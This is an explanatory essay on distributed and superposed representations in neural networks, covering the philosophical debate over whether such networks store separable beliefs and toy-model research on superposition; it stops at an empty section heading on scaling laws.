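# Tangled representations in neural networks, and whether untangled designs could match human-like intelligence

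## What is a connectionist network, and what does it mean to call its representations tangled?

A connectionist network is a computing system made of many simple units joined by connections whose numerical strengths are learned. The neural networks behind today's chatbots, image generators and translation programs are all of this kind. Such a system's knowledge is stored in the strengths of its connections, not written down by a programmer, and a large model can have trillions of connections. Researchers in AI, psychology and philosophy have argued for decades about whether people can read or correct knowledge stored this way one belief at a time, and whether a machine built from tidier parts could do the same work.

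### Units, weights and learning

Each unit in a network holds a number called its activation, and each connection between units has a number called its weight. Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, defines one unit's influence on another as the first unit's activation times the weight of the connection between them. The receiving unit adds up these influences and usually applies a simple function to the total, such as one that turns negative totals into zero. The input sets the activations at one end of the network, these determine the activations of the units further along, and the activations at the other end are the output. Any units in between are called hidden units. Activations change with each input, but weights change only during training, which is why Smolensky compares the weights to a conventional computer's program.

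A small network shows how learning works. It has four input units, A, B, C and D, and one output unit, whose activation should be 1 for things that like onions and 0 for things that do not. The network represents a chimpanzee by activating A and B. All four weights start at zero, so the output for the chimpanzee is 0, but the correct output is 1.

Gradient descent is the standard way to close that gap. For each weight, it works out which direction of change would shrink the error, then moves the weight a small step that way. If the error is half the squared difference between target and output, the step for each weight comes to

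step = learning rate × (target − output) × activation of the sending unit.

With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step adds 0.1 to each of the weights from A and B, which brings the output to 0.2. The weights from C and D do not change, because those units are off. The second step adds 0.08 to each of the weights from A and B, which brings the output to 0.36. The steps get smaller as the error does, and the two weights settle at 0.5 each, for an output of 1.

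In this network, a person decided that a chimpanzee switches on A and B. A network without hidden units has no internal representation and must use the coding it is given, as Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) point out in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*. Hidden units allow a network to form its own representations. A method called backpropagation carries the error back from the output to the earlier layers and calculates a small correction for every weight there too, so training also determines what the hidden units respond to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* describes the procedure for a network that sorts photographs of faces by sex, with one input unit per pixel. The weights start at random values, each photograph changes all of them slightly, and this sort of training typically takes hundreds of thousands of rounds. Language models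 learn in the same way, by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). Their training text usually contains trillions of tokens, according to Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*

A symbolic program would store the fact that chimpanzees like onions as a line of text. In Prolog, a programming language based on logic, the line could be `likes(chimpanzee, onions)`. Prolog has commands to add a line, print every line in the database, and delete a line. The tutorial *Database manipulation* adds the fact `happy(vincent)` twice, and the database then holds two copies. According to ECLiPSe's *retract(+Clause)*, a manual entry for one version of Prolog, the deletion command `retract` removes the first match and goes on to later ones only if the program backtracks, so a careless deletion can leave a copy behind. A general rule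 that all apes like onions would also let the program infer the deleted fact again. But the copy and the rule are lines of text too, so a person can search for them.

### Local and distributed codes

The most obvious way to represent things in a network is to give each its own unit, which is called a local representation. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) defines a distributed representation as one in which each item is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in the patterns for many items. Four units are enough to compare the two. The last three columns of the table give the output for "likes onions" after training.

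| Item | Local code (ABCD) | Distributed code (ABCD) | Local, after the chimpanzee lesson | Distributed, after the chimpanzee lesson | Distributed, after a hammer lesson too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 1000 | 1100 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gorilla | 0100 | 1010 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| Hammer | 0010 | 0101 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Saw | 0001 | 0011 | 0 | 0 | −0.33 |

With the local code, the lesson about chimpanzees changes only one weight. With the distributed code, it also raises the gorilla's output to 0.5, although the network has had no lesson about gorillas, because gorillas and chimpanzees share unit A. Hinton and colleagues, who introduced the example of chimpanzees and onions, consider this an advantage. A person who learns that chimpanzees like onions will probably think it more likely that gorillas do too. A distributed network makes the same adjustment automatically, while a local one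 needs an extra mechanism to make it.

The hammer's output has also risen to 0.5, through unit B. Learning that spreads to an item where it does not belong is usually called interference, but the same mechanism produced the sensible guess about gorillas. Training the network on both facts together (chimpanzees like onions, hammers do not) until it gets both right changes the weights to 0.67 for A, 0.33 for B, 0 for C and −0.33 for D. This returns the hammer's output to 0, but it also raises the gorilla's output to 0.67, even though the only new fact was about hammers.

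None of these four numbers stores only the belief that chimpanzees like onions. Setting A's weight to zero cuts the chimpanzee's output to 0.33 but also wipes out the guess about gorillas. Setting B's to zero leaves the chimpanzee's output at 0.67 and lowers the hammer's to −0.33. No choice of weights can change the chimpanzee's output alone, because the chimpanzee and the saw together use each unit once, as do the gorilla and the hammer, so the two pairs of outputs must always have the same sum. This limit is specific to this code. Hinton and colleagues work through a similar puzzle, telling words from non-words among a handful of three-letter strings, in which one distributed code fails and another succeeds.

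Sharing units also lets a network reach a given accuracy with fewer of them. Suppose that each unit covers a zone of some space, and that a point in the space switches on every unit whose zone contains it. Hinton and colleagues show that with *n* units and zones of radius *r* in a space of *k* dimensions, the accuracy of the code is proportional to *n* × *r*<sup>*k*−1</sup>. In six dimensions, doubling the radius makes the code 32 times as accurate. Larger zones help because they overlap more, and the combination of active units narrows down the point's position far better than any single unit could. But if several points are present at the same time and the zones are much wider than the gaps between them, the active units no longer reveal which combination of points is present.

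A distributed code can still be readable. In the four-unit example, A is on for both apes and D for both tools, so each could carry a label, but no sensible label fits B, which is on for chimpanzees and hammers. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, an informal note by an interpretability researcher, argues that the traditional term covers two distinct strategies. He illustrates them with coloured shapes, an example borrowed from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe. One network could have a neuron for each colour and a neuron for each shape, so that a green square switches on two of them. Olah calls this composition. Another could give every coloured shape an arbitrary pattern over just four neurons, as four binary digits can stand for sixteen numbers. This is superposition at its most extreme, and a later unit cannot in general pick out "green" from it by adding up weighted inputs.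 Olah attributes generalisation to composition and the saving in neurons to superposition, and argues that a network using more of one has less room for the other. If he is right, generalisation, the benefit that attracted psychologists to distributed codes, comes mostly from composition, the more readable strategy.

### Superposed, entangled, fractured

"Tangled" is a loose word, and people use it for at least three different conditions.

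Suppose a car has four warning lamps and six possible faults, each of which lights a different pair of lamps. A mechanic who knows the code can identify any fault that occurs alone. If two occur together, all four lamps may come on, and three different pairs of faults would produce that result. In a network, the equivalent of a fault is a feature, a property of the input that the network represents, usually as a direction in the space of activations. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) uses "superposition" to mean storing more features than there are dimensions, much as the car has more faults than lamps. The directions then cannot all be at right angles, so when one feature is active, others appear to be slightly active too. Like the lamp code, superposition works well when features seldom occur together. One symptom is the polysemantic neuron, which responds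 to several unrelated features, as unit B does.

A network's representations are tangled when changing one feature also changes an unrelated one. Similarly, in some old houses, flushing the toilet scalds whoever is in the shower because the two share a pipe. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) give the example of an image generator in which the neurons that alter a person's hair colour also alter the foliage behind them.

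A fractured representation has the opposite fault, because it splits up things that belong together. For example, a company might keep a customer's address in both its billing and delivery records. If the customer moves and a clerk corrects only the billing record, parcels will still go to the old house. Kumar and colleagues imagine a network with one mechanism for arithmetic in calculus and another for arithmetic in physics, so that learning a better method for the first does not improve the second. They compare this to spaghetti code in which a programmer has pasted slightly different versions of the same routine in many places. They hypothesize that conventional training tends to produce fracture and entanglement together.

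The conditions can still occur separately. The onion network has squeezed four items into three independent directions, so its items are superposed, and the hammer lesson that moved the gorilla shows that they are entangled. But it is not fractured, since whatever it has learned about apes in general sits in the weight from A. The company's two address books are each perfectly legible. The difference matters in practice, because a tool that separates superposed features does nothing to reunite a fractured one, and an engineer who finds and deletes one clearly labelled copy of a belief may have left another in place. ("Belief" here means only a proposition that a system has stored and acts on. It does not imply consciousness.)

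### The two claims

The first claim in the dispute is that it is hard to find a single belief in a distributed network, or to strengthen or remove one without side effects. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, argued for a version of this claim. Some people conclude that AI should be built from other components, a view usually associated with the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky.

The second claim is that neat modular designs, whose knowledge sits in separate parts that a person can read, cannot reach human-like general intelligence. The 2023 essay *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, by the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn, comes close to this claim. It argues that a generally intelligent system probably has to consist of a massive number of simple, uniform, connected units, or something functionally equivalent, because evolution has produced intelligence only in this way and because learned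 networks overtook decades of hand-built software within a few years. 1a3orn concedes that this is not proof. Even if the essay's thesis is true, it does not establish the second claim, because a system of billions of uniform units could still have learned to keep its knowledge in readable places, which would make it both connectionist and untangled.

A "modular" network can still use distributed representations. Hinton and colleagues expected a distributed system to have separate modules for things as different as mental images and sentence structures, with distributed patterns inside each module. Nobody can read individual beliefs from those modules. The second claim is about designs that are legible at a finer level than the module.

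The two claims are compatible, though they are often set against each other. The first describes what networks are like to work on, and the second is about what any other design could achieve. If both are true, legibility trades off against capability, and anyone who wants a system they can check belief by belief must accept a less capable one. If only the first is true, the solution is to build something else, however much engineering that takes. If only the second is true, networks are the only route to human-like intelligence, but they need not stay opaque. The first claim is about resistance, which is a matter of degree and which better tools can reduce. The second is about what cannot be done, so a single working counterexample would refute it.

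The debate between symbolic and connectionist AI is nearly as old as the field. In the 1960s, programs that manipulated symbols by explicit rules improved so quickly that they "swiftly outclassed" networks, according to Minsky (1990) in *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy*. Networks also needed more memory and computing power than was available. Interest in them revived in the 1980s. In 1988 Smolensky joked that connectionism had gone in half a decade from an obscure cult to a movement whose conferences resembled pep rallies, though he thought it far from clear that networks had the power for high-level cognitive tasks. Two years later, Minsky judged both approaches inadequate and wanted machines that combined them. Large language models have removed most of the doubt about networks' power. Griffiths and colleagues argue that today's networks perform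 comparably to people on abilities that were once the best evidence for symbols in the mind, such as combining familiar ideas in new ways. Researchers are now looking for symbols inside the networks themselves. A linguist would draw a sentence as a tree of words, but a network represents it as a long list of decimals with no visible order. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) replaced such lists with the output of an equation that pairs each word with its role in the sentence, and the networks, including seven large language models, behaved much as before. They could also edit the numbers for "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" so that a network behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one.

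## Why would a distributed network have no separate place for each belief?

The onion network had only four weights, so the difficulty of changing one item alone might be due to its size and its code. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argued that the difficulty has a more fundamental cause. They trained a somewhat larger network on simple facts about animals and concluded that no part of it stands for any one of those facts. They also concluded that if human memory works like this network, people do not have beliefs.

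### Beliefs as separate parts

The argument starts from folk psychology, which is what philosophers call the way people ordinarily explain each other's behaviour. Folk psychology treats a belief as something a person can gain or lose by itself. For example, Henry can wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. A belief also has a meaning, which explains its effects. Someone who thinks that snow delays the train, and then hears of snow, will usually expect a late train.

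In ordinary talk, a belief can also influence someone's thinking on one occasion and not on another. Ramsey and colleagues use the example of Inspector Clouseau. The butler tells him that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau knows that the hotel is closed for the season and that the morning train no longer runs. Either fact is enough to show that the butler is lying. We ordinarily assume that there is a fact about whether one belief, the other, or both led Clouseau to his conclusion.

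Ramsey and colleagues use the term "propositional modularity" to mean that beliefs are functionally discrete (a person can acquire, lose and use them separately), have meanings, and help to cause other thoughts and actions. Older models of memory have this property by design. In a semantic network, a diagram of labelled nodes and links, each stored proposition has its own node, which a programmer can delete without changing the others.

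A belief cannot always be lost separately from others, as Egan (1995) points out in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*. If Henry forgets that he has unplugged the phone, he also forgets that he has unplugged something and that nobody can ring him. A fair test can therefore require only that unrelated beliefs survive when one belief is removed.

### Seventeen facts about animals

Network A has 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. If every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, that makes 68 weights, plus five biases (a bias is a learned number that a unit adds to its total). The first eight inputs encode an animal and the other eight a property, so "Dogs have fur" is 11000011 00001111. The training set holds ten truths and six falsehoods:

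| | Fur | Paws | Fleas | Legs | Scales | Fins | Gills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | true | true | true | true | false | false | – |
| Cats | true | true | true | – | – | false | false |
| Fish | – | – | false | false | true | true | true |

Backpropagation adjusted the weights and biases until the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. The network then correctly classified two propositions that were not in its training data, "cats have legs" as true and "cats have scales" as false.

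According to Ramsey and colleagues, every answer draws on many weights, and every weight helps to encode many propositions. They conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether the stored fact that dogs have fur played a part in some other answer, as one could ask about one of Clouseau's beliefs.

They then trained Network B on the same sixteen propositions and one more, "Fish have eggs". The two sets of weights differ in many places, and no particular group of differences stores the new belief. The two networks also share no feature of their weights or units that identifies both as storing the fact that dogs have fur. Anyone who worked out how one network stored a fact would have to work it out again for the next.

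The comparison proves less than it seems to, because two networks that start from different random weights will usually differ throughout even if they learn the same facts. A better test is to add the seventeenth proposition to Network A and see how much has to change. With the published input codes, changing only eight weights is enough. The code for eggs, 11001000, switches on the ninth and tenth input units, which are off for all sixteen original propositions. Suppose an engineer gives the ninth unit the same four outgoing weights as the fourteenth and sets the tenth unit's four to zero. The hidden units then receive exactly the same totals for "Fish have eggs" as for "Fish have fins", so the network classifies both as true. It classifies the claims that dogs and cats have eggs as false, just as it does the claims that they have fins. None of the original answers changes, and restoring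 the old weights removes the belief about eggs, so by Henry's standard the belief is functionally discrete.

The same trick fails for "Dogs have fur", because other propositions use all of its units. Each hidden unit adds a subtotal for the animal to a subtotal for the property. Changing the first layer of weights therefore can't alter the total for "Dogs have fur" without also altering at least one of the totals for cats with fur, dogs with paws or cats with paws. The final answers might still be correct, since they only have to stay above 0.9 or below 0.1. Ordinary training would not make the isolated edit for eggs either, because it would also adjust the weights from the units that encode fish, two of which are on for every animal. So a network with distributed storage can still hold a discrete belief when some units are used only for that belief. Overlap makes separate storage difficult,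 and the amount of overlap depends on how the propositions are encoded and how the network is trained.

### Two conclusions of different strength

Ramsey and colleagues use "eliminativism" for the claim that some supposed kind of thing does not exist. Chemists once explained burning by a substance called phlogiston, and they concluded that it did not exist when a better theory had no role for it. But a bad theory can also be about something real, as Ptolemy's was about the planets. Ramsey and colleagues think that if human memory works like the network, beliefs are like phlogiston, because they find nothing in the network that a belief could turn out to be. They do not argue that human memory actually works this way.

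Stich, one of the three, later lost confidence in that last step. In *Do True Believers Exist?*, he points out that beliefs might exist even if common sense makes many false claims about them. The inference needs a theory of what words refer to when the theory behind them is wrong. If that theory of reference is strict, almost nothing exists, since every current theory probably contains a few errors; if it is lenient, even phlogiston exists, as a mistaken description of oxygen. Stich came to suspect that no theory of reference settles such cases, and that "there are no beliefs" is therefore neither true nor false.

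An engineer who wants to correct a network doesn't need to settle whether it has beliefs. The weaker claim, that a belief has no separate place in the network, is about where information is stored, and it would matter just as much if everyone agreed that networks have beliefs. It also needs fewer assumptions. The eliminativist argument requires the network to be a psychological theory in its own right, competing with theories of stored sentences. If the network merely implements such a theory, as a chip implements a program, the argument gives no reason to deny that beliefs exist, but the engineer still has to find them among the weights.

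### Looking for the beliefs elsewhere

Ramsey and colleagues consider whether their networks might store propositions separately in a way that casual inspection misses. A word processor may scatter the parts of a sentence across a computer's memory. Nobody could find the sentence by glancing at the memory addresses, but someone who knew how the program links them could erase it and leave the other sentences intact. They concede that a hidden code like this in a network would seriously undermine their argument, but reply that critics must show that one is likely, not just possible. That reply was reasonable in 1990, and it leaves the claim about networks open to refutation by experiment.

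Several critics proposed a more specific location for each belief, the network's activations. When Network A receives "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12. These values define a point in a four-dimensional space, and each proposition has its own point. Clark, in *Dealing in Futures*, finds it hard to see what a creature would lack if its behavior were as complex as ours and it had a region of activation space devoted to, say, the fact that a mouse is eating sesame seeds.

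Activations are too brief to store lasting beliefs. Most people have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, though they seldom think about it. A network, however, has only one overall activation pattern at a time, and it takes on the pattern for a proposition only while processing that proposition. The same is true of the readable features that researchers have since found in the activations of large models. These features can show what information a model is using now, but the information it is not using must be stored in the weights.

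A lasting belief may be the network's disposition to produce the right pattern when the question comes up, a disposition it has even when the question is absent, just as a sugar cube is soluble even when dry. Ramsey and colleagues accept that such dispositions last but deny that they are separate, because the same weights produce all of them. If Clouseau's memory were like Network A, nothing would distinguish an occasion when he relied on his belief about the hotel from one when he relied on his belief about the train.

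Egan answers that nobody needs a single account of both the beliefs a system is using and those it has but isn't using. Activations can explain the first kind, and weights and learning history can explain the second. Symbolic theories make a similar division, since no system has room to write down everything it believes. This is a fair defence of the word "belief", but the comparison makes the network seem more like a symbolic system than it is, because a person can still find the line in a Prolog program that contains the rule behind an unwritten belief.

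### Causes at a higher level

A belief can be a real cause of an action without being a single part of the network. Andy Clark, a philosopher sympathetic to networks, suggested identifying the belief behind an action by asking what would have happened without it. For example, a woman sees a car crash and dials 999. She would not have called if she had not believed there was a crash, but she would have called even if she had never believed that cats have fur. The crash belief was therefore a cause of her call and the cat belief was not, regardless of where either is in her head.

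Stich tests this proposal on Clouseau. Suppose that Clouseau used the train belief to reach his conclusion and did not use the hotel belief. Without the train belief, he might have remembered the hotel and reached the same conclusion, so Clark's test would wrongly find that the train belief played no part. Such cases are not unusual, because people often have several sufficient reasons for what they think. With a network, an investigator might improve on Clark's test by rerunning the same inference with each belief suppressed in turn, and then with both suppressed. But that requires a way to suppress one belief and keep the other, which Ramsey and colleagues say a distributed network lacks.

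Egan objects to an earlier step in the argument. Ramsey and colleagues infer that the representation of a proposition plays no causal role because no discrete part represents that proposition. This follows only if a cause has to be a discrete part, and they give no argument that it does. Egan compares this to genetics, where the gene for sickle-cell anaemia plays a distinct role even if the chemical structure that realises it has no special significance in biochemistry. This is a poor example, because the sickle-cell mutation is a highly discrete cause, a change to a single letter of DNA at a known position. The word processor supports her point better. The scattered pieces of a sentence form no natural unit for an electrical engineer, yet the sentence as a whole determines what the printer produces.

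Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, tried to refute the argument with a working counterexample. They take its core claim to be that if several representations share the same units and connections, then whenever one is causally active, all of them are. Egan describes their network as a very simple one in which a user can add or delete a single representation even though it is distributed. Ramsey replied that they had conflated two sets of features in the model, one causally discrete and the other distributed, and that neither set is truly both. He was more willing to concede that networks storing the same fact might have something in common.

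The problem with Ramsey's reply is that if "distributed" means that no belief can be altered separately, then distributed networks lack separable beliefs by definition, and we learn nothing from the claim about the networks people actually train. The edit for eggs raises the same difficulty. A defender could say that the belief about eggs is local because it has two input units to itself, although it also relies on the shared weights for fish. In practice, the important question is how far a change to one belief spreads, which an investigator can measure without first deciding which networks count as distributed.

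### Does common sense say anything about architecture?

Other critics accept the description of the network but question the description of common sense. Egan argues that people treat beliefs as internal causes but have no view about how those causes are built. By the age of six or seven, children can explain behaviour in terms of beliefs and desires, but there is no evidence that they have opinions about cognitive architecture. Adults widely agree about who believes what, though they know almost nothing about what beliefs are made of. On Egan's account, only a bizarre discovery, such as Martians operating a person's body by remote control, would show that the person has no beliefs.

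In *The Architectural Nonchalance of Commonsense Psychology*, Bogdan argues that propositional modularity can be read in two ways. If it requires only that some mechanism supports beliefs, a network will do as well as anything else. If it requires the mechanism itself to consist of separate, meaningful parts, a network could violate it, but ordinary people never committed themselves to that requirement. Bogdan adds that introspection does not support the case for separate parts. When his mind wanders, he notices loose associations of half-formed ideas, and if that were evidence about architecture, "connectionism would win hands down".

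Martin Davies, another philosopher, thought that common sense does commit us to a claim about internal structure. Someone who knows that Oscar and Elmer are bachelors can infer that each is unmarried. Davies held that both inferences must come from one underlying state, the person's grasp of what a bachelor is. A system can have tacit knowledge of a rule that nobody has written down, but only if a single mechanism accounts for every inference that fits the rule. Distributed networks seem to lack such a mechanism. Smolensky acknowledged that in these networks the pattern for coffee in a cup differs from the pattern for coffee in a jar, and that the two share only a family resemblance. Davies concluded that a creature with this architecture would not be a thinker. Egan replies that common sense requires mastery of a concept but no particular mechanism, and Clark regards a concept as a bundle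 of skills that may have nothing in common internally.

Stich (1994), in *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, a review of a book by Clark, complains that philosophers on every side, himself included, had made claims about what ordinary people think without testing them, and he calls for experiments. Egan's position is better supported because she appeals to studies of children. But if her position is right, "the system believes that the hotel is closed" implies nothing about the system's internal layout, so the sentence can be true without helping anyone who inspects the machine know where to look.

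Davies's test remains useful for that purpose, whatever common sense turns out to imply. A network fails the test when it handles one concept with several unrelated mechanisms, a fault called fracture. Editing such a network to correct its inferences about Oscar might leave its inferences about Elmer just as wrong. Ramsey and colleagues worried about a different fault, in which many beliefs share one set of weights.

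### Minsky's problem of opacity

Minsky reached a similar worry from engineering, without relying on a theory of belief. He called it the problem of opacity, meaning that the knowledge in a network's numerical coefficients is not accessible outside that network. For example, a network that has learned to judge from photographs whether bananas are ripe can send its judgments to a program that plans the shopping. But it cannot send the fact that brown spots are a sign of ripeness, because it does not store that fact as a separate item that the program could copy, check or apply to plantains.

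Minsky thought that opacity also obstructs learning, because it makes it hard to tell which parts of a network deserve credit for a success. Backpropagation solves this problem for single weights, but his complaint is about larger pieces, such as hypotheses. A program with explicit hypotheses can record which one led to a good result, keep it, and try a variation. Minsky says a network's old hypotheses "are not 'formulated'", so there is nothing definite to vary. He expected this to limit how far such networks could grow, but that forecast could be wrong without affecting the point about access.

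Representations become more opaque, in Minsky's sense, as they become more distributed. Opacity also occurs outside networks. A programmer can convert a compact logical rule into a long standard form whose individual terms mean nothing by themselves, which hides the rule's original structure. Minsky did not want engineers to avoid opaque methods altogether, because people often have to add up evidence without time to analyse it.

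Minsky suspected that distributed networks are so hard to interpret that even brains have evolved little ability to read their own. He guessed that some parts of the brain instead learn to model what other parts do, mostly by observing them from outside, "as though they were like miniature scientists". A perfectly accurate model would be pointless because it would only duplicate the network. A rough model that uses concepts the observing part already has is more useful, even if it is wrong in places. He inferred that the insights people seem to gain by examining their own minds are rarely genuine.

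He offers this as speculation and reports no experiments on it. If he is right, it explains how people can easily talk about single beliefs even though their brains may not store them separately. When someone says "I think the hotel is closed," one part of the brain would be summarizing what other parts tend to do. A machine built the same way could also report its beliefs fluently, and those reports would be evidence about its inner workings but not a direct readout of them.

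### What an investigator would find

Suppose a network encodes both of Clouseau's facts, along with thousands of others, and an investigator tries to remove the one about the hotel. Ramsey and colleagues predict that any change large enough to remove it will also disturb facts unrelated to hotels. They also predict that a method developed on this network will not work on another trained separately.

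Egan, with Forster and Saidel, allows that an investigator may find a pattern that is scattered across the network and looks arbitrary to anyone studying single weights, but can still be added or deleted as a unit. Clark thinks that everyday beliefs describe the combined skills of many networks, each of which handles part of the task, and he does not expect these beliefs to have tidy regions inside a single network. He cites the isolated deficits that follow brain injuries. On that view, the investigator should expect partial losses. For example, the system might say that the hotel is open but refuse to book a room there.

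Minsky would expect the most useful account of the network to be approximate, built largely from the outside and in the investigator's own terms. Reliably deleting one fact after another without affecting unrelated facts would be decisive evidence against the claim that no part of the network is a given belief. Anyone who could do that would have found the hidden code that Ramsey and colleagues admitted they could not rule out.

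## Why does training make networks store many features in the same neurons?

Ramsey and colleagues wrote the input codes for their animal facts by hand, so their network had some overlap before training began. In hidden layers, features come to share neurons without hand-written overlap. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) cites a polysemantic neuron, found in an image classifier, that responds to two types of animal face and to car bodies. Neurons that match a single clean feature seem to be rare in large language models, according to Elhage and colleagues.

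Some neurons look more polysemantic than they are. A neuron that responds to "bank" in sentences about money and in sentences about rivers may simply be detecting the word. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) applied standard polysemanticity scores to a set of ambiguous words and found that about 57% of the input pairs that activated the flagged neurons shared a word form. Much of the sharing is still real, and the usual explanation is that there are more features worth representing than there are neurons.

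### How more features fit than dimensions

A layer with *d* neurons has *d* activations, which define a point in a space of *d* dimensions. A feature's direction in that space is the pattern of activations that represents it. To read a feature, a later unit takes the dot product of the layer's activations with the feature's direction, multiplying each activation by the matching number in the direction and adding the results. Perpendicular directions have a dot product of zero, so features stored along them do not affect each other's readings. But a space of *d* dimensions has only *d* mutually perpendicular directions.

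A space with *d* dimensions can hold far more than *d* directions that are nearly perpendicular. If the dot product of any two directions of length 1 can be anywhere between −ε and ε, for some small number ε, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with *d*. A standard argument that picks directions at random shows that at least *e*<sup>ε²*d*/4</sup> fit. If ε is 0.2, which allows angles between about 78 and 102 degrees, 1,000 dimensions hold at least 22,000 directions and 2,000 dimensions hold at least 480 million.

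When features greatly outnumber dimensions, the largest overlap between their directions is at least about 1/√*d*, however the directions are arranged. Superposition therefore always causes some interference between features, and whether it is still worthwhile depends on how often features occur together.

For example, a network can represent five features in two dimensions by giving each a direction of length 1, spaced 72 degrees apart around a circle. Each active feature has the value 1, and the network adds up the directions of the active features. To read a feature, it takes the dot product of that sum with the feature's direction, adds a bias of −0.31, and replaces any negative result with zero. Neighbouring directions have a dot product of 0.309, which the bias just cancels. Directions two steps apart have a dot product of −0.809.

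| Active features | Reading of 1 | Reading of 2 | Reading of 3 | Reading of 4 | Reading of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 (neighbours) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 (not neighbours) | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All five | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When one feature is active, the network identifies it correctly, though with a reading of 0.69 instead of 1. (Trained networks make up the difference with slightly longer directions.) The network also identifies two neighbouring features correctly when both are active. But if features 1 and 3 are active together, their readings are both zero, and feature 2, which lies between them, wrongly reads as active.

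If each feature is active 1% of the time, independently of the others, the only active features are two non-neighbours on about 5 inputs in 10,000. If each feature is active 30% of the time, this happens on about 15 inputs in 100. Another 16 in 100 have three or more active features, and these inputs also come out distorted.

The alternative is to give two features perpendicular directions and guess the average value for the other three. At 1%, the pentagon's average squared error is about a fifth of the alternative's (0.006 against 0.030), so sharing reduces error when features are rare. At 30%, the pentagon's error is slightly higher (0.69 against 0.63).

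Larger spaces follow the same pattern. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares how wide a layer must be for different ways of reading it. If one fixed set of dot products has to recover every combination of *k* active features, the width must grow almost as fast as *k*². A slower procedure that searches for the smallest set of features that would explain the activations needs a width roughly proportional to *k*. In both cases, the required width grows only logarithmically with the total number of features, so a layer can store a very large number of them if each input uses only a few.

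### What the toy models learned

This geometry shows only that sharing is possible. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues tested whether training would find it. They generated lists of numbers, each number standing for the value of one feature. A feature was zero with a set probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. A small network had to squeeze each list into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it, using the same weights in both directions, plus a bias and a cut-off at zero. Training minimised the loss

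L = Σ *I<sub>i</sub>* (*x<sub>i</sub>* − *x′<sub>i</sub>*)²,

where *x<sub>i</sub>* is the true value of feature *i*, *x′<sub>i</sub>* is the reconstruction, and *I<sub>i</sub>* is the importance that the experimenters gave the feature.

"Toy Models of Superposition" describes a small network with five features and only two dimensions to store them in. When every feature was always active, the network gave the two most important features perpendicular directions and ignored the rest. When features were zero 80% of the time, it stored four of them in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When features were zero 90% of the time, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

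Without the cut-off at zero, none of this happened. The loss of such a linear network behaves like the sum of two terms:

Σ *I<sub>i</sub>* (1 − |*W<sub>i</sub>*|²)² + Σ<sub>*i*≠*j*</sub> *I<sub>j</sub>* (*W<sub>i</sub>* · *W<sub>j</sub>*)²,

where *W<sub>i</sub>* is the direction of feature *i*. The first term shrinks as the network represents more features, and the second grows as their directions overlap. In a linear network, the second always cancels out the gain from an extra feature. The cut-off changes the balance because it turns negative readings into zero, so two features that point in opposite directions do no harm unless both are active. A slightly negative bias removes small positive overlaps in the same way.

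The change from one arrangement to another was often abrupt. In a network with 400 features and 30 dimensions, Elhage and colleagues measured the fraction of a dimension devoted to each feature. The values clustered at 1/2 for opposite pairs, 2/3 for triangles, 3/4 for tetrahedra and 2/5 for pentagons. The researchers suspected that these neat shapes were partly specific to the toy model.

In these networks the directions had no particular relation to individual neurons, because the compressed layer had no cut-off of its own. When a network with ten features and five neurons had a cut-off there too, the result again depended on how rarely features were active. Every neuron had one feature if features were active at least half the time, and every neuron was polysemantic if they were active less than about 8% of the time. Between those levels, the network had both kinds of neuron, as real networks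 do.

Sharing neurons does little harm on average, but someone who chooses the inputs can make it do much more. Elhage and colleagues changed their inputs by up to a tenth of the average input size, in the most damaging direction, and found that the harm more than tripled as superposition formed. Shi and colleagues describe a later synthetic experiment with a similar result. Once the network had as many dimensions as classes, its directions became perpendicular, and all 1,000 attempted attacks failed.

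### When overlap helps

The toy features mostly occurred independently, but words and objects do not. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained the same kind of network on real text. Each input recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in a passage of Wikipedia, and the network had to reconstruct the input from far fewer dimensions.

"December" and "Christmas" often appear together. If their directions overlap, the presence of "December" raises the reading for "Christmas", which is usually correct. The network used such overlaps, and the months formed a circle in calendar order, with "Christmas" and "summer" near the months they go with. With 200 dimensions, words clustered by meaning, much as researchers have observed in language models. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions but returned when training included weight decay, a standard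 term that shrinks the weights.

Weight decay leads features to overlap because overlap allows smaller weights. A network that filters out interference with a cut-off needs a direction of about length 1 for every feature, so its squared weights add up to roughly the number of features. A network that relies on correlations between features can use shorter directions, whose squared lengths add up to only the number of dimensions. Real networks can mix the two methods.

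If directions overlap because their features go together, changing one feature will mostly affect related ones. That is better for someone editing the network than the pentagon, where the false reading could belong to any feature that lies in between. The side effects resemble the sensible guess about gorillas in the onion network, but they will still be wrong when an editor wants to change only the belief about chimpanzees.

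### Superposition and scaling laws

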